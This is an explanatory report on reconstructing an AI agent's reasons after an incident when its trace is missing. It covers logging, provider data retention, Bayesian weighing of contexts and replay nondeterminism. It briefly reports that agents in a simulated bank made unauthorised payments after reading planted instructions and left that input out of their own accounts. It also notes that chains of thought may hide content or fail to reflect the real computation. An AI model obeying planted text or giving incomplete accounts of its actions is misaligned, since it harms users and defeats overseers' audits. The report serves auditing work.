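# Reconstructing Why an AI Agent Acted When No Trace Was Recorded

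## What is being reconstructed when an agent left no trace?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task over many steps, choosing actions through software tools. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search records and pay bills. When an agent does something harmful or strange, someone usually wants to know why. The obvious place to look is the trace, the stored record of a run. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from first input to last action. Often the trace is missing or lacks the part needed to answer the question, and investigators have to work backwards from whatever survives. They can rebuild the agent's situation and run it again, try the same model in new situations, ask it for an explanation, or examine the numbers it computed internally. What these methods can establish depends on how an agent comes to act.

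### How an agent chooses an action

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the software around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the context, which is the text the model reads to choose its next action. The context usually starts with a system prompt, in which a developer or operator sets out the agent's role and rules. Next come the user's request and what has happened in the run so far.

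The model turns this text into activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and ends with a score for every token it could write next. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the context, and the model then computes the probabilities for the next token. If the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.6 and "ask" a probability of 0.4, two runs that were identical up to that token can diverge there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, count this randomness among the main differences between agents and ordinary software,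 whose code determines its behavior.

Some of the tokens form a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Others form a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, a call might name a payment function and supply an account number and an amount. The scaffolding executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes models that also reason between tool calls.

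*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of agents' errors, models an agent's next action as $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$. The action is drawn from a distribution $\pi$ that depends on the goal $g$ and the trace $\tau$ up to that step, which contains the earlier actions, their results, and the recorded reasoning, if there is any. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so differences between one step and another come from the context or from chance in the sampling. An investigator can therefore hope to find what made an action likely, but may not find anything that made it certain.

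The formula simplifies by treating the trace as the context. In working systems the two can differ, because the trace may include messages that had already dropped out of the context and may lack text that was in the context but was never stored.

### What a complete trace would hold

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators would need after an incident. Put together, their lists come to roughly this:

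- the system prompt, the user's requests, and every document, web page or message that entered the context;
- the chain of thought, the replies, and each tool call with its arguments;
- what each tool returned, its version and errors, and its state before and after (the contents of a shopping cart, for example);
- the exact checkpoint, meaning one fixed version of a model's weights, with the temperature, the random seed and the logs of the scaffolding;
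- timestamps and identifiers that tie these entries to one another.

Ezell and colleagues describe the settings, and access to the model itself, as useful mainly for reconstruction. They explain little by themselves, but nobody can rerun an agent properly without them. The AgentOps survey also includes the model's token scores and attention maps (which show how strongly the model weighted each part of the text), along with saved copies of the agent's memory and environment at each step. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see most of these internal numbers, so it can't store them.

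### How traces go missing

In the simplest case, nobody recorded the relevant part. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep reasoning or the permissions behind an action. Logging software can copy a tool call as it passes, but it can copy reasoning only if something exposes it. Of the 63 public papers, benchmarks and engineering notes covered in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), 37 clearly describe monitoring or traces, 23 do so in part, and 3 are unclear.

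An action may be impossible to reconstruct even when it appears in a log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. It also describes a hypothetical agent that sends an email after a policy check blocked its first draft and a person approved the second. If the log omits the blocked draft and the approval, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or tried to get around them. Other records are missing because providers and operators delete stored traces on a schedule.

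Providers also hide reasoning from their own customers. Anthropic tells customers that the reasoning text they receive is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. So a company that stores everything it receives may still have only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing. The provider may have the original, and outsiders occasionally see it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a pilot assessment in which AI developers shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

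Long runs also lose material through compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the run can continue. In OpenAI's version, the replacement is an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". An operator who kept the earlier messages knows what was summarized but cannot read the summary that the agent's later actions relied on.

In other cases, the records exist but are not linked to each other. Nian and colleagues point out that people copy an agent's output into a ticket or an email, and the copy loses the metadata that would link it to a run. When several vendors supply parts of one system, each may hold only the records for its own part. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, describes the same difficulty for groups of agents, whose planning is spread over so many contexts and handoffs that no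 single log records all of it.

Losing the link between an action and its inputs can do as much damage as losing the inputs themselves. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 64 saved cases from agents working in a simulated bank. Each agent had listed the inputs behind its actions by short labels such as "in-3". Two language models acting as investigators had to find where a particular value, such as an account number, had appeared earlier and which of those records the agent had cited. Without the table that matches labels to records, one of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet, still located the value correctly in all 64 cases. But in 28 cases only the table could settle which record the agent had cited, and Sonnet named one anyway in 26 of them. It was right in 22 of those 26, so scoring only the answers would have counted 22 guesses as findings.

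### Four things that "why" can ask for

Suppose the trace were perfect. "Why did it do that?" would still be several questions.

Someone who asks why an agent acted may want to know which inputs the action depended on, meaning the parts of the context that would have changed the action, or its probability, had they been different. They may want to know what the model represented as true, such as that a certain account belongs to a certain supplier, or what aim the action served. The action rested on these inputs, representations and aim, which together make up its decision basis. Finally, they may want to know the reason the agent gave, in its chain of thought or when questioned later. That reason is evidence about the decision basis, but it may be poor evidence.

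None of this requires a human-like mind. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, which they describe as labels for observable behaviour. A single action can also have more than one basis. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), the agent's choice of tool came from a policy, while the reservation number it entered had a separate source in the run's history.

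A case from the simulated bank shows how the four can differ. While preparing their attacks, Yun and colleagues planted instructions in material that agents would read during their tasks. In four runs, all on one bill-paying task, an agent then did something the user had not authorised. The researchers had asked it to list the inputs behind each action, and all four times its list for the unauthorised action left out the planted material, the input that probably mattered. The agent's aim is unclear, because the bank's records would look the same whether the model took the planted text as a genuine part of the job and was still trying to pay the bill, or treated it as a new order and dropped the bill.

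The evidence supports only "probably", because an agent can see a text before acting without acting because of it. In a different case, Yun and colleagues did remove the suspect input. The unauthorised action did not recur in two reruns without the input or in two reruns with it, so the test could not show whether the input had caused the action.

A surviving chain of thought would help, but it may not match the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and write a justification afterwards. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, even though the words do not reflect that computation. Or it may hide content in its choice and order of words. They also cite OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier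 models, and could do many more tasks without writing one. The trace of such a task may lack the reasoning because the model never wrote it down.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices, and the agent pays one into the wrong bank account. The payment record, system prompt and model version survive, but the agent's reasoning and the emails it read during the run are gone.

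The company has three candidate explanations: the agent may have received an email with altered bank details, confused two suppliers with similar names, or skipped a check to meet a deadline. The first concerns the agent's inputs, the second what the model represented as true, and the third its aim, since finishing on time would have taken priority over paying the right party. More than one could be true, because an agent trying to meet a deadline might be more likely to accept new bank details without checking them.

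Investigators rebuild the context as well as they can and run the agent many times, with and without the kind of email they suspect. The agent makes the payment in 60% of runs with the email and 10% of runs without it.

If the rebuilt situation resembles the real one, such an email makes the mistake six times as likely, but this doesn't show that an email arrived. Suppose the investigators had thought beforehand that one run in twenty contains an email like this. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 would contain one and produce 30 wrong payments, while the other 950 would produce 95. Only 30 of the 125 wrong payments, or 24%, would come from runs with an email. If the investigators had started from even odds, the same replays would imply a probability of about 86%. They also need to explain the 10% error rate in runs without an email, since something else can evidently lead to the wrong payment.

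Comparing the two rates is an instance of counterfactual replay: resuming a run from a rebuilt state with one thing changed, and comparing the actions with those of an unchanged replay. It relies on resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point to see how often each action occurs. It also relies on replay fidelity, or how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run or the distribution of runs it came from. Behavioural probing asks less of the records, because it puts the same checkpoint in newly designed situations to learn what drives it. A self-report is what a model says about the causes of its own action when asked. Activation-reading tools turn activations into labels, scores or sentences a person can read. Each of these methods needs something to have survived:

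| Record | In the purchasing case | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Survives | Fixes the action to explain, and lets investigators count which replays reproduce it. Tests no cause alone. |
| System prompt | Survives | Rebuilding part of the context for resampling, and counterfactual replay with single instructions changed, such as one about deadlines. |
| Model version | Survives | Resampling, counterfactual replay, behavioural probing and self-report, as long as someone still runs that checkpoint. Activation reading on rebuilt contexts, given access to the model's internals. |
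| Emails and tool results | Lost | Replay from the original context instead of a guess at it. With the checkpoint and access to its internals, recomputing the activations. |
| Chain of thought | Lost | Reading the reason the agent gave at the time, and testing it against replays. |
| Stored activations | Lost | Activation reading on the original run. |

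## How much of the missing record can be recovered?

When an agent acts through tools, many of the systems it uses keep their own records. In the purchasing case, the emails and the reasoning are gone, but the mail server may have logged which messages arrived that morning, and the supplier database may have logged which entry the agent opened. The model's provider may still hold a copy of everything the agent read. Investigators can collect the records that remain and assign probabilities to what they can't recover.

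### What survives outside the trace

A changed file shows what the agent wrote and often when, but not what it read beforehand. A sent message usually remains in the recipient's mailbox even after the sender's company has deleted its own copy. Database logs give better evidence of what the agent read. If a log contains the full query and someone can restore the database to its state at the time, rerunning the query should return what the agent saw.

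Network logs usually record addresses, times and amounts of data. They can show that the agent fetched a web page, but the page may have changed since. Billing records can also help if they count tokens for each request, because the count gives the length of the context. A request several hundred tokens longer than usual would be consistent with the context having included an extra email.

How long records survive depends mostly on the company. Accounting rules usually require it to keep payment records for years, while many companies overwrite network logs within weeks or months. Investigators also have to ask whether anyone, including the agent, could have edited the surviving records. *Auditable Agents*, the April 2026 paper by Nian and colleagues, ranks logs by their protection against tampering, from logs that anyone can change unnoticed up to entries with a digital signature that an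 outsider can verify.

### What the provider keeps

The provider's copy matters most because the request that produced the payment normally contained the whole context, including any email. Retention terms differ by company and product, and change often. The table shows the terms in November 2026 for OpenAI, from its developer documentation, and for Anthropic, from its *API and data retention*.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
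|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies sent through the programming interface | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs. One main interface also stores responses for at least 30 days by default. | Not kept by default, except 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on |
| Sessions of agents that the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Containers in which the agent ran code | Until they expire or the customer deletes them | Up to 30 days |
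| Content flagged as possible misuse | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |

For business customers who use its compliance service, Anthropic also stores transcripts of agent sessions that run on users' own machines for six years by default. Its terms for ordinary requests are less clear. Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days in an older policy, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and no storage by default on the newer page. Both can be true, since immediate deletion also falls within 30 days, but an investigator shouldn't count on finding a copy.

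Many business customers have also arranged for the provider to store nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic ended that option for its strongest models, except where it expressly agrees otherwise. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the stored copies are used to detect misuse, since some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them. For customers who reach the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the copy stays with the cloud company, so investigators would have to ask that company for it.

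OpenAI, by contrast, has previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow warning signal without the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The text can stay on the customer's own infrastructure, so the customer may hold the only copy.

Thirty days is short for this kind of investigation. A supplier that normally waits 30 days for payment may not complain until the provider has deleted its copy. OpenAI also limits the compliance logs it offers large customers to 30 days, and deleted entries cannot be recovered. It advises customers who want a longer record to download the logs continuously.

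Stored activations last even less time. Providers cache some of them to avoid recomputing them when the same text is sent again, and OpenAI keeps these for at most 24 hours. Researchers can sometimes recover text from activations, but only if someone saved them deliberately.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, under the record-keeping rule reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. This legal category includes AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its sale, or monitoring its operation.

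Article 12 of the EU AI Act gives a detailed minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification systems. That list includes the times of each use and the input that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, the article does not mention prompts, tool results or reasoning, so a company could comply and still lack the part of the trace that would explain an action.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisations that use the systems.

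None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a week before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of Article 12 is unchanged. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside the high-risk category.

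### Recovering who wrote what

*Auditable Agents* reports experiments on how much of several agents' collaboration on a document an auditor could reconstruct from its text alone. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe the method in full in *When Only the Final Text Survives*.

An auditor can work out which agent wrote each part of a text if the software planted a signal during writing. Each agent has a secret key, and at every token the software shifts the model's scores slightly in a way set by that key. A reader can't see the difference, but over a long enough passage the chosen tokens match that agent's key better than the others'. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text, measures how well the tokens in it match each key, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

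The researchers removed the agents' names, the boundaries between their contributions and the logs of how they had worked together. In teams of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order in which one agent's text followed another's, scoring 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match.

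Two language models that received only the text, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, attributed less than a third of the tokens to the right agent. Random guessing among the four agents would get a quarter right. A statistical method that compared passages with a prototype of each agent's text got 73% to 77% right without any planted signal. So an investigator who has other samples of the agents' writing may be able to work out some of who wrote what, even if nobody prepared for an audit.

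Finding which agent had caused a failure was much harder. The researchers tested three diagnostic methods on transcripts of failed tasks in which people had already identified the agent at fault. When the transcripts included the agents' names, the methods picked the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. Without the names, they were right in 0% to 4% of cases, and adding the signal raised that to 22% to 24%.

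The signal has to be in the text from the start, and heavy rewriting gradually removes it. The evidence also comes from the group that built the tool. More importantly, the method identifies who wrote a passage but not why. The purchasing case involved only one agent, so the method would add almost nothing there.

### Correct answers without evidence

Investigators increasingly give surviving records to a language model and ask it what happened. In a simulated-bank study published in October 2026, Yun and colleagues tested whether the answers are based on the evidence supplied. They had complete logs and withheld parts of them from the models, so they could check every answer.

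The researchers started from 96 saved episodes and used a fixed rule to choose one target action from each of the 64 that contained a suitable one. The target was generally the first action with a text argument after the agent had read outside material, and the rule gave priority to a payment's recipient over other arguments. The choice did not depend on whether an attack had succeeded or on how well the models later did, so nobody could pick cases to suit a conclusion.

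In one case, the agent opened a bill that contained an account number and then sent money to that account. It listed "in-3" as the input behind the payment. Sonnet correctly answered that the agent had cited the bill. But the records given to Sonnet did not support this answer, because they left out the table linking "in-3" to the bill. Sonnet gave the same answer when the researchers added the table, which supplied the missing evidence.

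In the 28 cases that needed the table, Sonnet named a record without support 26 times and was right in 22. The other model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, declined to answer more often but was less accurate when it guessed. It named a record without support in 21 cases and was right in 12.

Adding the table gave Luna a supported answer in 21 of the 28 cases and Sonnet in 24. An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden most of this benefit. Over all 64 cases, the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the complete record rose only from 46 to 49, while the number that the supplied evidence justified rose from 26 to 49. (An answer of "cannot tell" counts as justified where the evidence is insufficient.)

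The guesses are usually right, but a real incident has no complete record to check them against, so an investigator could not tell the 22 good guesses from the 4 bad ones. The guesses also seem to succeed for a reason that may not hold in the most important cases. In 24 of the 28 cases, the agent had cited a record containing the value it used, so assuming that an agent cites its real source usually works. That assumption fails when an agent takes an account number from a planted message and cites something else, and investigators are far more likely to examine such a case.

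Checking one model's answer against another's is weak protection against unsupported answers, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct answer without the evidence to support it. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels did better than either model, correctly answering or declining to answer in all 64 cases. Even with the table, each model gave 15 answers that the evidence did not justify. All the cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, so the error rates may not carry over to other settings.

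Missing evidence can also make a question unanswerable. When checking whether an agent followed a rule, Nian and colleagues accept "undecidable" as a valid result, alongside "complied" and "violated". If the purchasing company requires a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, and no system recorded calls, nobody can determine from other logs whether the agent broke the rule.

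### Weighing what the agent might have read

An investigator who can't establish what the agent read can still say how likely each possibility is. The procedure is to list the candidate contexts, estimate how often each would lead to the observed action, and combine those rates with how plausible each context was beforehand. Bayes' rule does the combining:

$$P(C_i \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid C_i)\,P(C_i)}{\sum_j P(a \mid C_j)\,P(C_j)}$$

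Here $C_i$ is one candidate context and $a$ is the action. The prior, $P(C_i)$, is the probability of that context before considering the action. $P(a \mid C_i)$ is the probability of the action in that context, which investigators can estimate with replays. The posterior, $P(C_i \mid a)$, is the probability of the context given the action.

The prior should include the surviving side evidence. Suppose the investigators again start with one run in twenty containing an altered email, or odds of 1 to 19. They then find that the mail server logged a message from outside the company with "invoice" in its subject line shortly before the payment. They judge such an entry to be 4.75 times as likely if an altered email arrived as if none did. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 1 to 4, or a prior of 20%.

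The replay rates of 60% with an altered email and 10% without one give the payment a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds become 6 to 4, and the posterior is 60%:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.20} = 0.6$$

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the log entry and the payment are independent once we know whether an altered email arrived. That could be wrong, because a genuine invoice from another supplier would also produce the log entry and might have confused the agent.

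"No altered email" also covers several different situations, and the 10% is an average over them. Splitting it up shows what else might have happened. In this illustration, the investigators think there was a 10% chance that the agent saw two suppliers with similar names and no altered email:

| Candidate context | Prior | Wrong payments in replays | Prior × rate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
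| Altered email | 20% | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| No altered email, two similar supplier names | 10% | 45% | 4.5% | 22.5% |
| Neither | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 17.5% |

The altered email is still the best explanation, but there is a 40% chance that no such email arrived.

The investigators can often get stronger evidence from the records they already have by defining the action more narrowly. So far they have counted any payment to a wrong account. But the payment record also gives the account number, and suppose it belongs to nobody in the supplier database. An agent that mixed up two suppliers would have paid the other supplier's account, so the investigators can now count only payments to unknown accounts. If only a tenth of the wrong payments in replays without the altered email went to unknown accounts, the rate for those replays falls from 10% to 1%. If all the wrong payments in replays with the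 email did, the rate for those stays at 60%. The likelihood ratio is then 60, and the posterior rises to about 94%.

Even 94% would apply only to the kind of email the investigators put into the replays. They could not use it to recover the real email's wording or identify who sent it.

### When the true context is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the contexts on the list, so the posteriors add up to 100% even if the list leaves out the actual one.

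The altered email to which the investigators assigned 60% might never have existed. Someone might instead have entered a wrong account number in the supplier database a week before the payment, and the agent looked it up and paid. If someone else has since corrected the entry, every replay uses the right number. Investigators who never think of this possibility will still assign 60% to the email, and running ten thousand more replays would only make the figure look more precise.

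If they had given the database error a prior of 10% and found that it leads to the wrong payment 95% of the time, the probability that the altered email was the cause would have fallen to 39%, and the database error would have been nearly as likely, at 35%.

Investigators can add "something else" to their list, but its rate is unknown because they can't replay a context they haven't thought of. They can still calculate how much that rate could affect the result. If "something else" has a prior of 10%, the altered email's posterior lies between 39% and 60%, whatever the unknown rate is. If a conclusion holds across that range, the incomplete list is less worrying.

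The denominator of the fraction can also suggest that the list of possible contexts is incomplete. It is the overall probability of the action across the listed contexts, which is 20% in the example. Suppose instead that the replays had produced the wrong payment in only 0.6% of runs with the email and 0.1% without it. The posterior would still be 60%, because the ratio between the two rates is unchanged, but the overall probability would be 0.2%. An agent that pays thousands of invoices will sometimes do rare things, but when every listed context makes the action that unlikely, there is a serious possibility that the real one is missing from the list.

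An overall probability that is too high is also suspicious, and investigators can check for this against the surviving payment records. If the agent has paid 1,000 similar invoices and sent three of the payments to the wrong account, then replays without any altered email that go wrong one time in ten can't closely resemble those runs. The investigators would need to find out how the rebuilt context differs before trusting either rate.

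## Can the same run be executed again?

Replays give trustworthy rates only if they behave like the original run, either exactly or in distribution. In an exact replay, the agent writes the same tokens and takes the same actions. In a distributional replay, each action has the same probability as in the original run, but any single replay may turn out differently.

Suppose the purchasing company had lost the agent's chain of thought but kept all its inputs and the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. An exact replay would reproduce the same reasoning and activations, and the company could check it against the agent's surviving replies and tool calls. But every exact replay would also produce the same payment, so the company wouldn't learn whether the payment was almost inevitable or a rare accident. To learn that, or whether a change to the context makes the payment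 less likely, it needs distributional replay, which uses fresh random draws. Distributional replay generates reasoning the agent could have written, so it can't recover the lost chain of thought.

In the actual case the emails are gone, so the company can't attempt an exact replay and can only approximate a distributional one, which is also harder to check. Investigators can compare an exact replay with one recorded run, but they need records of many similar runs to check a distributional replay, because a single run doesn't show how often each outcome occurs.

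### Why identical requests get different answers

Replaying the model's part of a run requires the same checkpoint and the same sampling settings (the temperature and any rule that discards unlikely tokens). An exact replay also requires the same seed, though on most servers even that isn't enough.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. At that setting the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so there are no random draws for a seed to control. The model still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

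The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, and the software splits these up differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can slightly change the scores an agent's request receives.

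Repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives identical results every time, according to Thinking Machines Lab. The lab therefore argues that differences between repeated runs of ordinary text generation don't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a popular explanation.

These tiny differences can change the outcome when a choice is close. Suppose the software picks "pay" whenever a random draw falls below 0.6. If the draw was 0.59995 and rounding moves the boundary to 0.5999, the replay picks "ask" instead. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the draws but not the numerical differences. Longer runs are more likely to diverge, and the first changed token alters the context for everything that follows. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a run of 20,000 tokens would have about a 14% chance of replaying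 without a change.

Some models are more likely than others to give different output when a run is repeated. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some parts of the network, and *DiFR* (2025) reports that the choice of parts can depend on what other requests are in the batch. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that changing the type or number of chips can also change the answer, even at temperature 0.

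### What it costs to remove the differences

The simplest remedy is to process each request alone, but *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) notes that this severely reduces how much text a server can produce. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new kernels.

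LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the widely used serving program SGLang adopted the approach. *CoRun* (2026) found that the approach can reduce throughput much more than the first test suggested, by up to 74%. It proposes a method with less overhead, which schedules requests and pads batches instead of requiring every kernel to be batch-invariant. The slowdown may be why deterministic serving is, in the words of *LLM-42*, "largely confined to debugging and verification".

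The original run usually shared an ordinary server with an unknown mix of other requests, which limits what investigators can do afterwards. If they switch to deterministic kernels, their replays will match each other but may all differ from the original.

Companies that rent a model have even less control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, repeated three requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of calls they compared matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed, though a customer could not tell whether it had.

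### Is it still the same model?

Most customers request a model by name and trust the provider to run it, but one name can cover several checkpoints. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users noticed that it had become excessively agreeable, and the company reversed the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name stayed the same throughout. An investigator who reran an agent a week after an incident could have tested a different model without knowing it.

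Providers offer dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to avoid this problem. Ristea and Mavroudis checked six OpenAI names, four of them dated, by sending the same request 69,600 times between March and May 2026. Each response included a code identifying the configuration that produced it. The steadiest dated name returned 37 different codes in two months, and another returned 163. No code accounted for more than 19% of any model's responses.

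A new code doesn't prove that the weights changed, since the code also reflects hardware and serving software. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. The company now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in the model's output instead. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate, so the researchers average them over several requests and compare the averages from two periods:

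$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens observed, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. To test whether chance could explain $S$, the method shuffles all the measurements into two random groups many times and recalculates $S$ each time. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, something has probably changed. In tests on small open-weight models, the method could detect one additional training step. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

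Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, for more than four months. Using a stricter threshold, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a one in five chance of changing within three months. The rate varied widely, though, and the researchers detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

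They couldn't confirm what caused the suspected changes. Of the four providers they contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The test also can't distinguish a change in weights from a change in hardware or software.

The two studies seem to disagree about OpenAI. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 configuration codes for it the following spring. The different periods may explain this, but it is also plausible that most configuration changes barely affect the model's scores. That would help distributional replay but not exact replay, which can fail because of a rounding difference.

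Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For interfaces that return only text, *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a test for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each response would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the responses together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature to fit the whole batch. A provider fails if too many responses are still unusually surprising.

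When a provider substituted another model 10% of the time, the test caught it with 200 requests in at least 69% of simulated audits. This held in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% for each of 26 honest endpoints. After the researchers calibrated an earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it caught nothing in the two main comparisons that included it.

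The new test also did badly on one substitute, the previous release of the advertised model running on its developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the test never caught it at 10% substitution and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. Investigators are especially likely to face a model closely related to the original, because providers replace models with newer versions. The test requires the advertised model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

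To tell whether a closed model is still the one that acted, investigators need a measurement from before the incident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether a model's weights are the same now as when the model was first measured. A company that first measured the model after the incident can find out whether it has changed since that measurement, but not whether it is the model that acted.

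### What laboratories promise to keep

Sometimes a provider has withdrawn the checkpoint altogether. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app in February 2026 but left it available to developers "at this time". It did the same with the GPT-5.1 models in March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Other sellers follow their own schedules. According to Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's cloud service retired its standard deployments of two dated GPT-4o versions on 31 March 2026, after which requests return errors. Ristea and Mavroudis were still using both versions through OpenAI in May. An investigator may therefore find a checkpoint at one seller after a different seller has dropped it, although differences in hardware and software would make an exact replay unlikely.

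Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) contains the clearest promise to preserve old models. Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from the announcement onward. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI laboratories.

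The promise doesn't give customers access to retired models. In 2025 Anthropic said only that it was exploring ways to keep some of them available to the public. It then did so for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), paid subscribers can still use the model, and developers can request API access. Without a similar exception, outside investigators would need Anthropic's help to run a retired model. They would also need to get the original system prompt and settings elsewhere, since the promise covers only weights. Anyone who saved a copy of an open-weight model can run it again.

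### Restoring the agent's world

An agent that gets different results from its tools may act differently even if the model is identical. Investigators have to restore the files and databases it used and set the clock to the original date, because the agent may treat the same invoice differently in March than in December. Outside services are harder to restore, because investigators can't return a bank or a website to last month's state. They usually play back recorded responses instead, which works only while the replayed agent makes the same requests. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's hosted-model check, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had already diverged from the original path.

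Random numbers are easy to overlook. Programs typically take them from a long sequence determined by a seed. To resume a program halfway through a run, investigators need both the seed and the program's position in that sequence.

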